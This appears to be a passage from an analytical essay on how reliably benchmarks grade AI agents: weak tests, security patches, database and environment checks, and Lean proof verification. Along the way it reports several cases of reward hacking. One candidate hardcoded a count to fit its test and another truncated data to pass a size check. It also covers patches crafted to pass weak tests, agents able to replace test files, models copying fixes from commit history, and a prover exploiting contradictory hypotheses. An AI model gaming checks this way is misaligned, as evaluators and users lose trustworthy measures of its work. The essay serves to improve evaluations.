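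Another candidate had to move readers' notes from one book record to another in a library catalogue and count those it could not move because of a conflict. The test contained exactly one conflict. The candidate reported 1 however many conflicts there were, and it abandoned the whole move instead of moving the notes without conflicts. A test with two conflicts exposes the constant count, and a test with one conflict and one movable note exposes the abandoned move.

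This looks like a program fitted to its test, but Yao and colleagues make no claim about the model's intent. The benchmark hid the test from the model, but the prompt described a conflict as "one failure", so the model may have taken the constant from there. Their evidence of fitting is stronger for a candidate that had to compress saved data. The test checked only that the result was shorter than an earlier version. The candidate's code cut off the end of the compressed data, which made it unreadable, and a comment in the code read "Just force it to be strictly smaller if possible".

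Both kinds are false acceptances and inflate a score equally. Yao and colleagues do not report how common each kind is. SWE-ABS classified 100 patches that its new tests rejected, and attributed 47 to faulty logic and 35 to incomplete fixes. These categories are consistent with ordinary oversights, but they do not rule out fitting to the tests.

A model that tries to exploit weak tests can often succeed. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which an attacker searched for patches that were known to be wrong but would still pass. It found one for 18.4% of the sampled SWE-bench Verified tasks in a single attempt, and for 28.5% when it could keep trying. These patches exploit gaps in the tests rather than interfere with the tests or the grading harness.

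### Security patches that stop the crash

Weak tests are a particular problem for security patches, because many benchmarks test a patch by running a single input that used to crash the program and checking that it no longer does. An agent using GPT-5.6 Sol passed 97.3% of the 300 such tasks in SEC-bench under the original checks. *PatchBench* (2026) warns that agents may have memorised the published fixes, and that a patch may only suppress the observed crash or may break normal functions.

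Le, Shi and Xing (2026), in *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks*, measured the difference between stopping a crash and passing the developers' tests. They collected 112 past bugs from 84 projects, along with the tests the developers added when fixing each one. One bug was in PHP's `range` function, which lists the values between two endpoints. The call `range(9.9, [])` crashed because the function treated a non-text input as text. One possible patch returns an error unless both endpoints are text. It stops the crash and passes PHP's existing tests, but it rejects `range(9.9, '0')`, which PHP is supposed to accept. Only the test the developers added with their fix catches this.

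| Model | Stops the crash | Passes the developers' tests | Share of crash-stopping patches that fail the developers' tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.0 | 77.7% | 43.8% | 43.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84.8% | 48.2% | 43.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.2% | 60.7% | 32.7% |

The projects' older regression tests hardly helped to identify wrong patches, since between 94.6% and 97.3% of each model's patches passed them. For Opus 4.7, a benchmark that checked only whether the crash was gone would have accepted 33 patches that the developers' tests rejected. Some of those patches may be correct, because the developers' tests may be overspecified.

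The failing patches also differ in how dangerous they are. Le and colleagues call a patch that stops the crash but breaks part of a feature "strictly worse than no fix at all", because it gives false assurance. This seems too strong for the PHP patch, which blocks the unsafe operation but also breaks some valid calls. A patch that blocks only the known input and leaves the flaw open to other inputs would be much worse, and the pass rates do not distinguish between the two kinds of patch. In *AI vulnerability patching has a grading problem*, an article for the news site Help Net Security, Pogorelec (2026) advises buyers of patching tools to ask whether a reported score also includes the maintainers' tests.

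Showing the agent the crashing input widened the gap between stopping the crash and passing the developers' tests. Le and colleagues ran Sonnet 4.0 on 62 bugs in Go programs, with and without the short program that triggers the crash. With it, the share of patches that stopped the crash rose from 69.4% to 95.2% (16 more bugs), while the share that passed the developers' tests rose from 41.9% to 48.4% (four more).

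## Checking what an agent did in its environment

A harness can test a patch by running it, but many tasks for agents don't end in a piece of code. An agent might cancel a booking, reorganise files from a terminal, or change a setting by clicking through menus. The candidate is then the whole sequence of actions, and the result is a changed environment. A verifier can inspect the record of those actions, the state of the environment afterwards, or both.

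### One cancellation under three checks

Suppose a customer asks an airline's agent to cancel booking B17 because of a change of plans. The customer also has a booking B18 and wants to keep it. The agent has tools for looking up customers and bookings and a tool that cancels a booking, records a reason and refunds the fare of $240. Under the airline's policy, the agent must ask for explicit confirmation before it cancels anything. A verifier could use any of these checks:

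```python
# 1. Compare the tool calls with an expected list
calls == [("get_booking", "B17"),
          ("cancel_booking", "B17", "change of plans")]

# 2. Compare the final database with an expected one
after == expected

# 3. Run queries on the final database
after["B17"].status == "cancelled" and after["B17"].refund == 240
```

The table applies them to seven possible runs.

| What the agent does | Correct? | Tool calls | Final database | Queries |
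|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looks up B17, confirms and cancels | Yes | PASS | PASS | PASS |
| Finds B17 through the customer's profile instead | Yes | FAIL | PASS | PASS |
| Records the reason as "plans changed" | Yes | FAIL | FAIL | PASS |
| Cancels B18 as well | No | FAIL | FAIL | PASS |
| Also opens a stranger's record | No | FAIL | PASS | PASS |
| Makes the expected calls, but the cancellation returns an error | No | PASS | FAIL | FAIL |
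| Cancels without asking for confirmation | No | PASS | PASS | PASS |

Comparing tool calls rejects more correct runs than the other checks do, because an agent can usually find the same information in several ways. But it is the only check that detects the agent opening a stranger's record, since reading a record doesn't change the database. Its other weakness is that it passes a run in which the cancellation failed, because the list of calls shows what the agent requested, not whether the request succeeded.

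Comparing databases catches the loss of B18, even if nobody anticipated that mistake, and the result doesn't depend on the route the agent took. However, the comparison rejects a harmless difference in wording. The queries accept either wording because they check only B17's status and refund, so they also miss the loss of B18. None of the checks catches the missing confirmation, which would have been part of the conversation.

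A further query could check that no other booking has changed. AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents write programs to operate nine simulated apps, takes this approach. *When Interfaces Speak* (2026) reports that AppWorld's tests check the final state for both task completion and unintended changes. Test writers have to decide which changes a correct run may make, and if they forget a legitimate change, the test will reject correct runs that make it.

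Comparisons of tool calls can be looser too. *τ²-Bench* (2025), a customer-service benchmark, requires every expected call to appear in the record but allows other calls. If the only expected call is the cancellation of B17, this check would accept the run that went through the customer's profile, but it would also accept the run that cancelled B18 as well.

Even comparing single calls needs care, because a call that states a default value can have the same effect as one that omits it. Yin and colleagues dropped five tasks from the function-calling benchmark BFCL because their answer keys conflicted with the rules on default arguments. In the same study, GPT-6 Astra wrote a verifier for a banking task. The verifier's list of permitted tools omitted a read-only query that the task allowed, and the verifier rejected all nine correct solutions.

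### Expecting a single final state

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known benchmark that grades agents by comparing databases. A language model plays a customer of a shop or an airline, and the agent must help the customer while following a written policy. Each task stores the database changes that a correct agent would make. A run passes if its final database is identical to the one those changes produce and the agent's messages contain the required strings.

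In one task, a customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange two other items. If only the return or the exchange is possible, the customer prefers whichever saves more money and wants to know both amounts. The only permitted change to the database is the return of the bottle, and the agent's messages must contain "54.04" and "41.64". The agent may look up any information.

This method works only if exactly one final state is correct. The researchers therefore specified each customer's wishes in enough detail to allow only one outcome. They ran every retail task more than 40 times with GPT-4 Turbo and reviewed the tasks with zero or low success rates. They acknowledge that an agent can pass while breaking the policy, for example by issuing a return without the customer's explicit confirmation.

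Cuadron, Yu and colleagues (2025) found in *SABER* that, on τ-bench, each additional deviation in a step that changes the environment reduced the odds of success by up to 92% on airline tasks and 96% on retail tasks. This is partly because the verifier checks the database, which a step that only reads information cannot alter.

The expected states were often wrong. Princeton HAL's *τ-bench (airline, original)* reports that 24 of the 50 airline tasks have known faults in their grading or specification. Princeton HAL's *τ-bench (airline, clean)*, which describes the cleaned-up set, mentions answer keys that cancel flights the policy forbids cancelling. An agent that follows the policy fails such a task, while one that breaks it can pass.

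Sierra, the company behind the benchmark, has since corrected many tasks with help from outside audits, as its *𝜏³-Bench* explains. The current version came out in March 2026 and, according to Harbor's *tau3-bench*, has 375 tasks in four domains. Passing the new banking tasks still depends on whether the agent updates the database correctly.

An expected state can also be wrong because nobody thought of another solution. In one airline task from τ²-Bench, a customer wants to change a basic economy flight. The policy forbids this, so the benchmark's expected outcome is a refusal. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5* describes how the model found that the policy let any customer change cabin, and let customers in other cabins change flights. The model upgraded the booking, then changed the flight, and the benchmark scored the run as a failure.

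Anthropic's announcement calls this solution legitimate, but the model's system card, as quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Claude Opus 4.5*, describes it as "loophole exploitation". The behaviour disappeared when the policy made clear that it was meant to prevent modifications by any route. The failure was a false rejection under the policy's original wording, though perhaps not under the airline's presumed intention. The benchmark's maintainers could either add the upgraded booking to the accepted states or rewrite the policy to forbid it.

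### Checks written for each task

Desktop and terminal tasks rarely have a single correct final state. Two agents can produce equally good spreadsheets that differ in many bytes, so benchmarks such as OSWorld and Terminal-Bench use checks written for each task. Epoch AI's *Terminal-Bench* describes each task in that benchmark as a folder with an instruction, an environment and a test script.

OSWorld tests agents that operate a computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard. The latest version, OSWorld 2.0, was released in June 2026 and has 108 tasks. The median task takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours. Epoch AI's *OSWorld 2.0* explains that each task now has many weighted checkpoints instead of a single check. The leaderboard reports the average share of checkpoints satisfied and a stricter score that counts a task only if every checkpoint passes.

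The stricter score is sensitive to small faults in the checkpoints. If a task had 20 checkpoints and each wrongly failed 1% of correct runs, independently of the others, a correct run would pass all 20 only 82% of the time (0.99²⁰). The average is less sensitive, but it can give an agent credit for doing very little. For example, a checkpoint that requires the user's other files to be intact is already satisfied before the agent starts.

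### Credit for doing nothing

The airline tasks in τ-bench have a similar problem. If the customer asks for something the policy forbids, the correct final database is the same as the initial one, so an agent that does nothing also ends with the correct database.

In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) found that 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail tasks were of this kind. An agent that returned only empty responses therefore scored 38% on the airline tasks, while an agent based on GPT-4o scored 35%.

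The researchers call this an overestimate of 38%. That is right for the empty agent, which solved nothing and so had an *f* of 0.38. But GPT-4o's score wasn't necessarily too high by the same amount, because an agent that reads the policy and explains the refusal deserves to pass. Both agents leave the database in the same final state, so checking it can't tell them apart.

A check on the agent's reply could distinguish them, but it can also be weak. Another 2% of the airline tasks and 3.6% of the retail tasks require the reply to include text from the database. An agent that recited the entire database would pass these too, because the verifier only checks for the required string.

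Zhu and colleagues assessed ten benchmarks with a checklist. In seven, the grading did not reliably show whether the agent had completed the task. Seven had faults in the tasks themselves, such as shortcuts or impossible requests. These are some of the faults whose effects they measured:

| Benchmark | Fault | Reported error in the score |
|---|---|---|
| τ-bench, airline | Doing nothing passes tasks that call for a refusal | 38% too high for an empty agent |
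| WebArena | The grading ignores irrelevant extra content and accepts some empty replies | 1.4–5.2% too high |
| CVE-Bench | A command in a log counts as a successful attack, even if the command never ran | 32.5% too high |
| OSWorld, Chrome tasks | Websites changed after the benchmark's release | 28% too low |

The CVE-Bench fault resembles the cancellation that returned an error because both verifiers check for evidence of an attempt rather than its effect.

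The checklist has three rules for comparing final states. The expected states should include every state a successful agent could produce. The comparison should cover parts of the environment that the task does not involve, so that it catches side effects. And the required change should be complex enough that an agent can't make it by accident or with a trivial action. The refusal tasks break the last rule because they require no change.

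### When the environment fails

Many of OSWorld's checks located parts of a web page by their position or label in the page's code, and 13 of the 46 Chrome tasks broke when the websites changed. Zhu and colleagues report that this lowered the score of the agent UI-TARS by 28 percentage points. That seems high, because 13 of 46 is 28%, so the score could fall that far only if UI-TARS would otherwise have solved all the broken tasks.

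A website can also change between two runs of the same agent. One task in the first version of Terminal-Bench was to download a YouTube video. Merrill and Shaw (2025) recall that a solution that worked one day might fail the next because YouTube kept changing its bot protections. According to Snorkel AI, OSWorld 2.0 avoids such changes by hosting its own copies of 31 common websites. The copies make runs comparable, but they will resemble the real web less as it changes.

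Software packages cause the same problem less visibly. Terminal-Bench 2.0 stored a ready-made image of each environment, but some tasks still downloaded packages while they ran. When the Terminal-Bench maintainers released version 2.1 in May 2026, they listed nine tasks whose external dependencies had changed. In the later paper, Buchanan and colleagues count 12 such cases and expect more, since other packages will change too. Eight more tasks had too little time, memory or other resources for at least one valid approach to finish reliably.

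These and other defects wasted many tokens. Buchanan and colleagues calculate that 28.8% of the tokens used in failed attempts at the repaired tasks went to work that version 2.1 shows to be solvable.

Resource limits can also change a score, even when every task is sound. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports a gap of 6 percentage points on Terminal-Bench 2.0 between the setups with the most and least generous resource limits, which is often larger than the gap between leading models. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes runs that failed because many parallel tasks exceeded the download limits of outside services.

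Terminal-Bench 4.0 addresses time-outs by giving every task eight hours, which leading models rarely or never exceed. Most of the remaining errors are refusals and responses that exceed the model's output limit.

Scores also vary when the environment works perfectly, because a model may act differently each time. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus) collected 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified. A score based on one run per task varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which run was used. Some variation remained at temperature 0, the setting meant to remove randomness from the model's choice of words. Each verdict may still be correct, because different runs produce different patches. The paper recommends running each task several times, which also helps reveal unstable environments. But repeated runs don't help if a package has disappeared, because every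 run will fail.

### What "not checked" would change

A verifier that returns only pass or fail has to count a broken website as a failure by the agent. Zhang and colleagues distinguish a valid negative verdict from a failed attempt to verify. A third verdict, "not checked", would record that distinction. Some evaluators already have a similar outcome, such as "no valid decision" in Yin and colleagues' work. The charts for Terminal-Bench 3.0 mark each run as a pass, a fail or an error.

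Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks, passing 60 and failing 25, and the other 15 end in an error that may not be its fault. If the only verdicts are pass and fail, those 15 count as failures and the score is 60%. Reporting errors as a third verdict lets readers see that the true score lies between 60% and 75%, assuming the other 85 verdicts are right. The evaluators can then repair the environment and repeat those 15 runs. If they saved the agent's work and only the grading failed, they can repeat the grading alone.

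Dropping the 15 tasks and reporting 60 out of 85, or 71%, is fair only if errors are unrelated to how well the agent would have done. Often they are related. For example, a time-out is more likely on a hard task or with a slow model. The Terminal-Bench maintainers saw Sonnet 5 sometimes run out of time or exceed its output limit. It used 21.6 billion tokens on its leaderboard run, compared with 6.5 billion for Opus 5. Leaving out its errors would remove some of the tasks it struggled with most.

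The third verdict, "not checked", therefore needs a rule about causes. If the agent knows its time limit and exceeds it, "fail" is reasonable, provided a valid solution could finish in time. If an outside service goes down, the verdict should be "not checked". An agent that fills its own disk and crashes the test script should fail, because otherwise agents could avoid failures by breaking their environments. Evaluators can help separate these cases by running the reference solution under the same conditions. If it also fails, the environment is probably at fault, but a pass doesn't rule out a temporary outage during the agent's run.

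### Keeping the grader and the answers out of reach

Zhu and colleagues found that agents could replace the test files in SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of software engineering tasks. An agent that did so could have scored 100% without completing any of the tasks.

Grading the result in a fresh copy of the environment keeps the tests and answers out of the agent's reach. Terminal-Bench 3.0 runs the agent and the verifier in separate containers (isolated software environments). When the agent finishes, the harness copies the files the agent produced to the verifier's container and saves them for any later regrading. Other changes the agent made to its container don't carry over to the verifier's.

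This separation can make side effects harder to detect. If the harness copies only a finished report, the verifier can't check whether the agent deleted the data the report was based on. When side effects matter, the harness has to copy enough of the environment to reveal them. Some Terminal-Bench tasks pass large parts of the environment to the verifier, such as database snapshots or images of entire virtual machines.

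A fresh copy also doesn't help if the agent finds the answer while working. In SWE-Bench Pro, a project's commit history, the record of changes to its code, can include the developer's fix. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, some models copied the fix from that history instead of solving the task. For this reason, Artificial Analysis replaced SWE-Bench Pro with DeepSWE in its coding index in June 2026.

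The replacement raised OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5 from 65 to 76 points, moving it ahead of Claude Code with Opus 4.8, which had 73. Codex had scored only 31 on SWE-Bench Pro, compared with 64 to 84 on the other benchmarks. Copying by other models might explain part of this change, but so might SWE-Bench Pro's many faulty tests. The Decoder does not name the models that copied.

A copied fix is usually a correct patch, so accepting it is not a false acceptance. Even if the verifier has *s* = 1 and *f* = 0, the pass rate will overstate how well the model can repair software. No test of the patch's behaviour can detect the copying, because the same patch would be correct if the model had written it unaided. Evaluators have to remove the later history before the agent starts, or examine the record of what it read.

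An environment can also contain answers left over from earlier work. Zhu and colleagues cite KernelBench, a benchmark of programs for graphics processors, which left correct results in memory that a candidate program could read. They recommend clearing all leftovers before each task.

Removing answers is harder when a task requires the internet. Terminal-Bench 3.0 gives agents open internet access and tells them not to look for solutions or hints for the specific task. Its maintainers call this instruction "surprisingly effective", but it works only if the agent complies. For version 4.0, they removed two tasks because their solutions had become public.

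## Proof checkers and the statements they check

Test suites and environment checks cover only the inputs and runs that someone tries. A proof checker can confirm a claim about infinitely many cases, because it checks a general argument instead of examples. Many benchmarks of formal mathematics use Lean, a language in which people write both mathematics and software. This is a complete theorem in Lean:

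```lean
theorem add_swap (a b : Nat) : a + b = b + a :=
  Nat.add_comm a b
```

The part before `:=` is the statement that *a* + *b* = *b* + *a* for all natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on). The part after it is the proof, which here cites a fact from Lean's library. The library's proof of that fact uses induction. It shows that the equation holds when *b* is 0, and that whenever it holds for one value of *b* it also holds for the next, which together cover every pair of numbers.

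Longer proofs usually rely on tactics, commands that work out some of the steps automatically. Tactics are complicated programs and may contain bugs, so Lean translates their output into a much simpler language. A small program called the kernel then checks every step of the translated proof. *Type Checking in Lean 4* explains that keeping the kernel small makes the system more trustworthy, because users don't have to trust the many features built around it.

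A Lean proof is therefore a certificate. If the kernel works and checks the whole proof, a wrong proof can't pass. In most evaluations, the model receives a formal statement and has to supply the proof. But the evaluation is usually meant to show whether the model can solve a problem first written in English, and the kernel can't check that the formal statement matches the English.

### Two faulty statements

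```lean
theorem impossible (n : Nat) (h : n < 0) : n = n + 1 :=
  absurd h (Nat.not_lt_zero n)

theorem undo (a b : Nat) : a - b + b = a :=
  sorry
```

The first theorem's conclusion is that a number equals the next number, and the kernel accepts the proof. The hypothesis `h` limits the claim to natural numbers below zero. No such numbers exist, so the theorem has no exceptions and is called vacuous, and any other conclusion would have been equally easy to prove.

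The second statement is false, although it looks like school algebra, because subtraction on natural numbers stops at zero in Lean. For example, 2 − 3 is 0, and adding 3 gives 3 instead of 2. No proof can therefore replace `sorry`, which is Lean's placeholder for a missing proof. The statement would be true for integers, or with the hypothesis that *b* is at most *a*.

Both faults occur in real benchmarks. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) discusses a problem that defines *P* = *t*² − 12*t* + 180 and asks on which day *t*, from 1 to 6, *P* equals 160. The answer is day 2, since 4 − 24 + 180 = 160. The Lean version uses natural numbers, so *t*² − 12*t* becomes 0 on all six days. *P* is therefore always 180, and no model can prove the expected answer.

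In another problem, from the benchmark FormalMath, the terms *a*<sub>*d*</sub> of a sequence, taken over the divisors *d* of *n*, add up to 2ⁿ for every positive whole number *n*. The Lean version also imposes this condition on *n* = 0. Lean's library gives 0 an empty set of divisors, so the condition becomes 0 = 1. No sequence satisfies it, so the theorem is vacuous.

### An audit of five benchmarks

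Ammanamanchi and colleagues follow a problem through five stages:

1. Someone takes a problem from a competition, a textbook or a paper.
2. A person or a model translates it into a Lean statement.
3. A prover, a model that writes proofs, attempts it.
4. The kernel checks the proof.
5. The grading harness turns the verdicts into a score.

The kernel's guarantee covers only the fourth stage. The original problem may still be false, the translation may change its meaning, and the harness may accept a proof that the kernel never fully checked.

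The researchers audited miniF2F (488 competition problems), ProofNet (371 undergraduate problems), FormalMath (5,560), CombiBench (100) and ProverBench (325). Some of these exist in several versions, so the audit covered 13 versions with 10,318 problems, counting copies separately. Automatic checkers produced 4,833 findings.

Most of the findings are only warnings, and a flagged statement may still be fine. For example, the checkers flag a subtraction on natural numbers if they can't prove that the second number is no larger than the first. There were 796 such warnings, and another 1,518 were about possible division by zero, which Lean defines as 0. The researchers examined 55 warnings from ProverBench by hand and found that 42 pointed to real problems.

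The checkers mechanically established the fault in 398 findings. Half of these (199) are axioms in ProverBench's files, which are claims declared true without proof. Another 79 are counterexamples to the benchmark's statement. These counts don't measure the share of faulty problems, because one statement can produce several findings and the versions overlap. The number of proven faults ranged from 0 to 13 across seven versions of miniF2F, so the choice of version matters, but papers often don't specify which one they used.

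Faults can move a score in either direction:

| Fault | Example | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| The formal statement is false | A problem about 997 points in a plane allows them all to be the same point | Lowers it, because no proof exists |
| Part of the task is missing | A competition problem asks for an inequality and for the cases of equality, but the Lean version has only the inequality | Raises it |
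| The hypotheses contradict each other | In a problem about repeating words, no number below *N* may be a period, but Lean always counts 0 as one | Raises it, because any conclusion follows |
| A file declares the claim as an axiom | | Raises it if the prover may cite the axiom |

A model exploited the contradiction in the problem about repeating words. It proved that 0 is a period, derived a contradiction, and used it to prove the required statement.

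To measure the first effect, the researchers corrected 20 statements with proven faults. DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B then solved three of them and Kimina-Prover-8B solved two, though neither had solved any of the originals. On ProofNet, however, repairing statements that were too weak lowered the provers' pass rates. The two effects can partly cancel each other out, as in the audit of CodeAssay.

Experts can also misjudge a fault. Dropping part of the conclusion makes a problem easier, but dropping a hypothesis makes the claim cover more cases, which usually makes it harder to prove, or makes it false, as with the 997 points. Ammanamanchi and colleagues nevertheless list missing hypotheses among the faults that typically make a problem easier. Their main example is the Lean version of a ProofNet problem about vector spaces, which omits the condition that one of the spaces is finite-dimensional.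 They call this condition essential, but the result is true for all vector spaces, so the Lean version is a valid generalisation.

### Listing what a proof assumes

A Lean proof that contains `sorry` compiles with a warning, and harnesses normally reject it. But in versions before 4.20.0, a bug could let the tactic `apply?` leave a gap in the proof without triggering the warning. At least three proofs claimed for DeepSeek-Prover-V2 depended on this bug.

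The remedy is to add the line `#print axioms add_swap` after the theorem. Lean then lists every axiom the theorem depends on, including those inherited from other theorems. According to Lean's reference manual, three standard axioms (`propext`, `Classical.choice` and `Quot.sound`) are harmless. If `sorryAx` appears, some part of the proof is missing. A name containing `_native` means the proof relied on running compiled code, so users have to trust Lean's compiler as well as its kernel. Any other axiom is an assumption that someone added.

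In *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving*, Bodla and Yang (2026) ran this check on every compiled proof that three provers produced for four benchmarks. They found `sorryAx` only in proofs by DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, and only on PutnamBench, a set of university competition problems. The standard scan for the word "sorry" had missed these proofs. The table shows how many of the 659 problems each prover solved with 128 attempts per problem, made either separately or through the researchers' tree search, which breaks a problem into smaller goals.

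| Prover | Method | Solved before the check | Solved after the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B | Separate attempts | 18 | 10 |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B | Tree search | 44 | 25 |
| Goedel-Prover-V2-8B | Separate attempts | 22 | 22 |
| Goedel-Prover-V2-8B | Tree search | 36 | 36 |

DeepSeek's prover with tree search had the highest score before the check but was 11 problems behind Goedel's after it. The comparison between the two search methods hardly changed, because the check removed a similar share of DeepSeek's proofs with each method.

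A proof that uses only accepted axioms may still prove the wrong theorem. If the model submits a whole file, it could change the statement or one of the definitions. For high-risk uses, Lean's manual recommends a tool called comparator. The evaluators write the statement in a file that the model can't edit. Comparator builds the model's proof in a sandbox, checks it again outside the sandbox, and confirms that it proves the evaluators' statement. This protects the statement from tampering, but the evaluators still have to state the theorem correctly.

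### Checking a statement against its source

A language model can compare a Lean statement with the English original, but it may raise many false alarms. When Ammanamanchi and colleagues tried this on 92 problems, Claude Sonnet 4.5, an older model, found 87% of the labelled errors, but only 30% of its alarms were correct.

Mei and Douglas (2026), in *Beyond LLM Judge*, combine such a comparison with other checks in their ongoing translation of a large reference work on mathematical functions into Lean. In one check, called back-translation, a model translates the Lean statement into English without seeing the original or any code comments, and a second model compares this English version with the source. Where possible, a program also checks numerically whether the formula holds at sample points.

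The vacuity check replaces the theorem's conclusion with `VacQ`, a made-up claim that Lean has no facts about, and recompiles the finished proof. The proof of `impossible` would still compile, because it uses only the contradiction in the hypothesis. The proof of `add_swap` would fail, because a fact about addition does not establish `VacQ`. If a proof still compiles with this conclusion, the theorem's hypotheses are probably contradictory. The check can miss a contradiction that the proof doesn't use, and it can't run without a finished proof.

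One theorem in the project passed every check except the vacuity check, which exposed a contradiction in its assumptions. The theorem concerns the zeros of the Fresnel integral, which are complex numbers. The source lists the zeros in one quarter of the plane by increasing absolute value, but the Lean version assumed a list of the same zeros by increasing real part. No such list exists, because some of these zeros have real parts arbitrarily close to 0, so no zero can come first. The models had judged the translation faithful, and the proof had compiled.

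The researchers tested the combined method on 471 statements from their project, of which 289 were wrong, some deliberately so. It accepted 105 statements, including 5 wrong ones, so *f* was 1.7% (5 of 289). GPT-5.5 alone accepted 28 wrong statements, for an *f* of 9.7%. However, the combined method accepted only 55% of the correct statements, compared with 82% for GPT-5.5. That may be acceptable when building a library, since people or other models can review the rejected statements. But in an evaluation of how well models translate mathematics, the combined method would reject almost half of the correct answers.

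The numerical check can also find errors in the source. In a set of graduate-level problems called Beyond Compilation, it flagged 41 statements labelled correct in the dataset, and expert review found defects in all of them. One was an accurate translation of a false claim about how closely a series approximates a function. Comparing the Lean version with the English could not have revealed this error, because the two agreed.

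### Comparing two formal statements

If the evaluators already have a correct Lean statement, they can use it as a key for grading a model's translation. The same statement can be written in many forms, so they need a way to match the translation to the key. Requiring a Lean proof that each statement implies the other is one way, but it also accepts unrelated statements. For example, "5 is prime" and "the square root of 2 is irrational" imply each other in Lean because the library proves both, so a proof of either one can ignore the other. Stronger provers make the test less reliable because they can prove more true statements outright.

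An existing program, BEq+, limits the tactics that a proof may use and tries to ensure that the proof mentions the other statement. Li, Ammanamanchi and colleagues (2026), in *SemantEq*, show that a proof can mention a statement without needing it. Their method requires a chain of small steps that turns one statement into the other, and a second chain that leads back. It allows four kinds of step:

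- rearranging the logic, such as changing "if A, then if B, then C" to "if A and B, then C"
- rewriting with an equation or an "if and only if" theorem from the library
- adding a variable or replacing one with a particular value
- weakening the statement, for example by dropping one part of an "and".

The last two can lose information, so the method needs a chain in each direction. A program searches for the chains and checks that the finished proof relies on the other statement.

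The researchers compared the two methods on 1,303 pairs of statements from a benchmark called ProofNetVerif. Recall is again *s*.

| Method | Labels | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| SemantEq | Revised | 100% | 65.6% |
| BEq+ | Revised | 95.8% | 61.8% |
| SemantEq | Original | 100% | 51.4% |
| BEq+ | Original | 96.6% | 48.8% |

The revised labels raise both recall figures because the researchers reclassified 102 pairs as not equivalent. They reviewed 88 of these because their own tools had not accepted them, which could make SemantEq look better than it is. But SemantEq is also ahead on the original labels, so the revision does not explain its lead. Even on the revised labels, it rejects about a third of correct translations.

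A language model can find chains that the search program misses. Li and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol write the proofs and then inspected each one for forbidden steps. On a set of 407 equivalent pairs, this raised recall from 65.4% to 81.1%. The inspection was necessary because the model, when asked only for proofs that compile, proved both directions for 43 to 45 of the 104 non-equivalent pairs, depending on the prompt. None of these pairs passed the inspection.

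A mistake in the evaluators' own statement does the same damage as a wrong answer key.

### Programs with proofs

Lean can also check proofs about programs. A formal specification then replaces tests, and the proof shows that the program meets the specification for every permitted input. *Verina* (Ye, Yan and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of such tasks. Each task comes with a description in English, a reference program, a formal specification and a proof that the program meets the specification. It also includes test cases and examples of inputs that the specification should exclude. A model may have to write the program, the specification, the proof, or any combination.

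A proof covers every input, including those that tests miss, but a wrong program can still pass if the specification is wrong. For example, if a formal specification requires "the second item from the end of the sorted list", the sorting program that gave the wrong second-largest number for "5 5 3" meets it on every input, and a proof checker would confirm this. A better specification requires that the output appear in the list and that exactly one distinct value in the list be larger.

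In *VeriEquivBench*, Zeng, Che and colleagues (2025) look for specifications that are too weak. They use Dafny, a language with a verifier that tries to prove automatically that a program meets its specification. In one example, a program returns the larger of two numbers, *a* and *b*. Its specification requires only that the result be at least *a*, so a program that always returned *a* would also pass.

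They add a second proof in the opposite direction. The verifier takes an arbitrary value that satisfies the specification and tries to prove that it equals the program's output. With *a* = 2 and *b* = 7, the value 3 satisfies the weak specification, but the program returns 7, so the proof fails and shows that the specification is too weak. A program and specification pass only if both proofs succeed.

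This test shows that the program and the specification agree, but not that either matches the task. A program that returns the *smaller* number would pass if its specification also described the smaller number. On newly written problems, Claude Sonnet 4 produced a matching program and specification for 10.3% of the tasks, but more than half of these pairs did not do what the task asked. The researchers therefore also translate the specification back into English and compare it with the task.

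The test can also reject good specifications, because it requires them to allow only one output. If a task is to find the position of 5 in a list that contains it twice, a sound specification may allow either position. The program returns only one of them, so the second proof fails.

Human experts find specifications hard to write too. Zeng and colleagues examined 50 expert-written examples from an earlier benchmark, DafnySynthesis. A previous review had found errors in 10% of them, and the new test flagged nine more. That count may be too high, because one of the nine is a program that swaps the first and last elements of an array, and the researchers faulted its specification for not requiring the array's length to stay the same. Dafny arrays can't change length, so the requirement would add nothing.

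### What people still have to read

A mathematical result from October 2026 shows how much people may still have to read even with a formal proof. *The LeBrun–Salamon Conjecture Is True in Dimensions up to 56* (Daura Serrano, Gohr and colleagues, 2026) addresses the conjecture that a family of curved spaces contains only the examples mathematicians already know, called Wolf spaces. The researchers used GPT-6 Astra and other models extensively to develop the proof, then built a partial version in Lean to check it.

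The Lean version has about 240,000 lines and uses only the three standard axioms. Lean's kernel checks the individual proof steps, so no person has to. But the proof depends on up to 17 results from earlier papers that Lean's library doesn't contain. The researchers wrote these into the theorem as hypotheses, so listing the axioms does not reveal them. A reader has to find them in the theorem's statement and compare each one with the literature. Some are not stated in that form in the papers and follow only by a short argument, which the reader also has to check.

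The reader also needs to know what the terms in the theorem mean, and the project adds about 500 definitions to Lean's library. GPT-6 Astra reviewed a sample of 50 and classified seven as needing close study. The researchers estimate that 40 to 50 of the 500 would take significant work to check, although the sample's rate would suggest about 70. The formal theorem also covers less than the published one. It establishes that the spaces have a certain symmetry, but the step from that symmetry to the list of Wolf spaces has not been formalized in Lean.

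The researchers acknowledge that the theorem could still be vacuous. Their definitions might describe spaces that can't exist, or one of the assumed results might be false in the form they gave it. They could rule out the first possibility by constructing a Wolf space in Lean and showing that it fits the definitions, but they have not done this yet.

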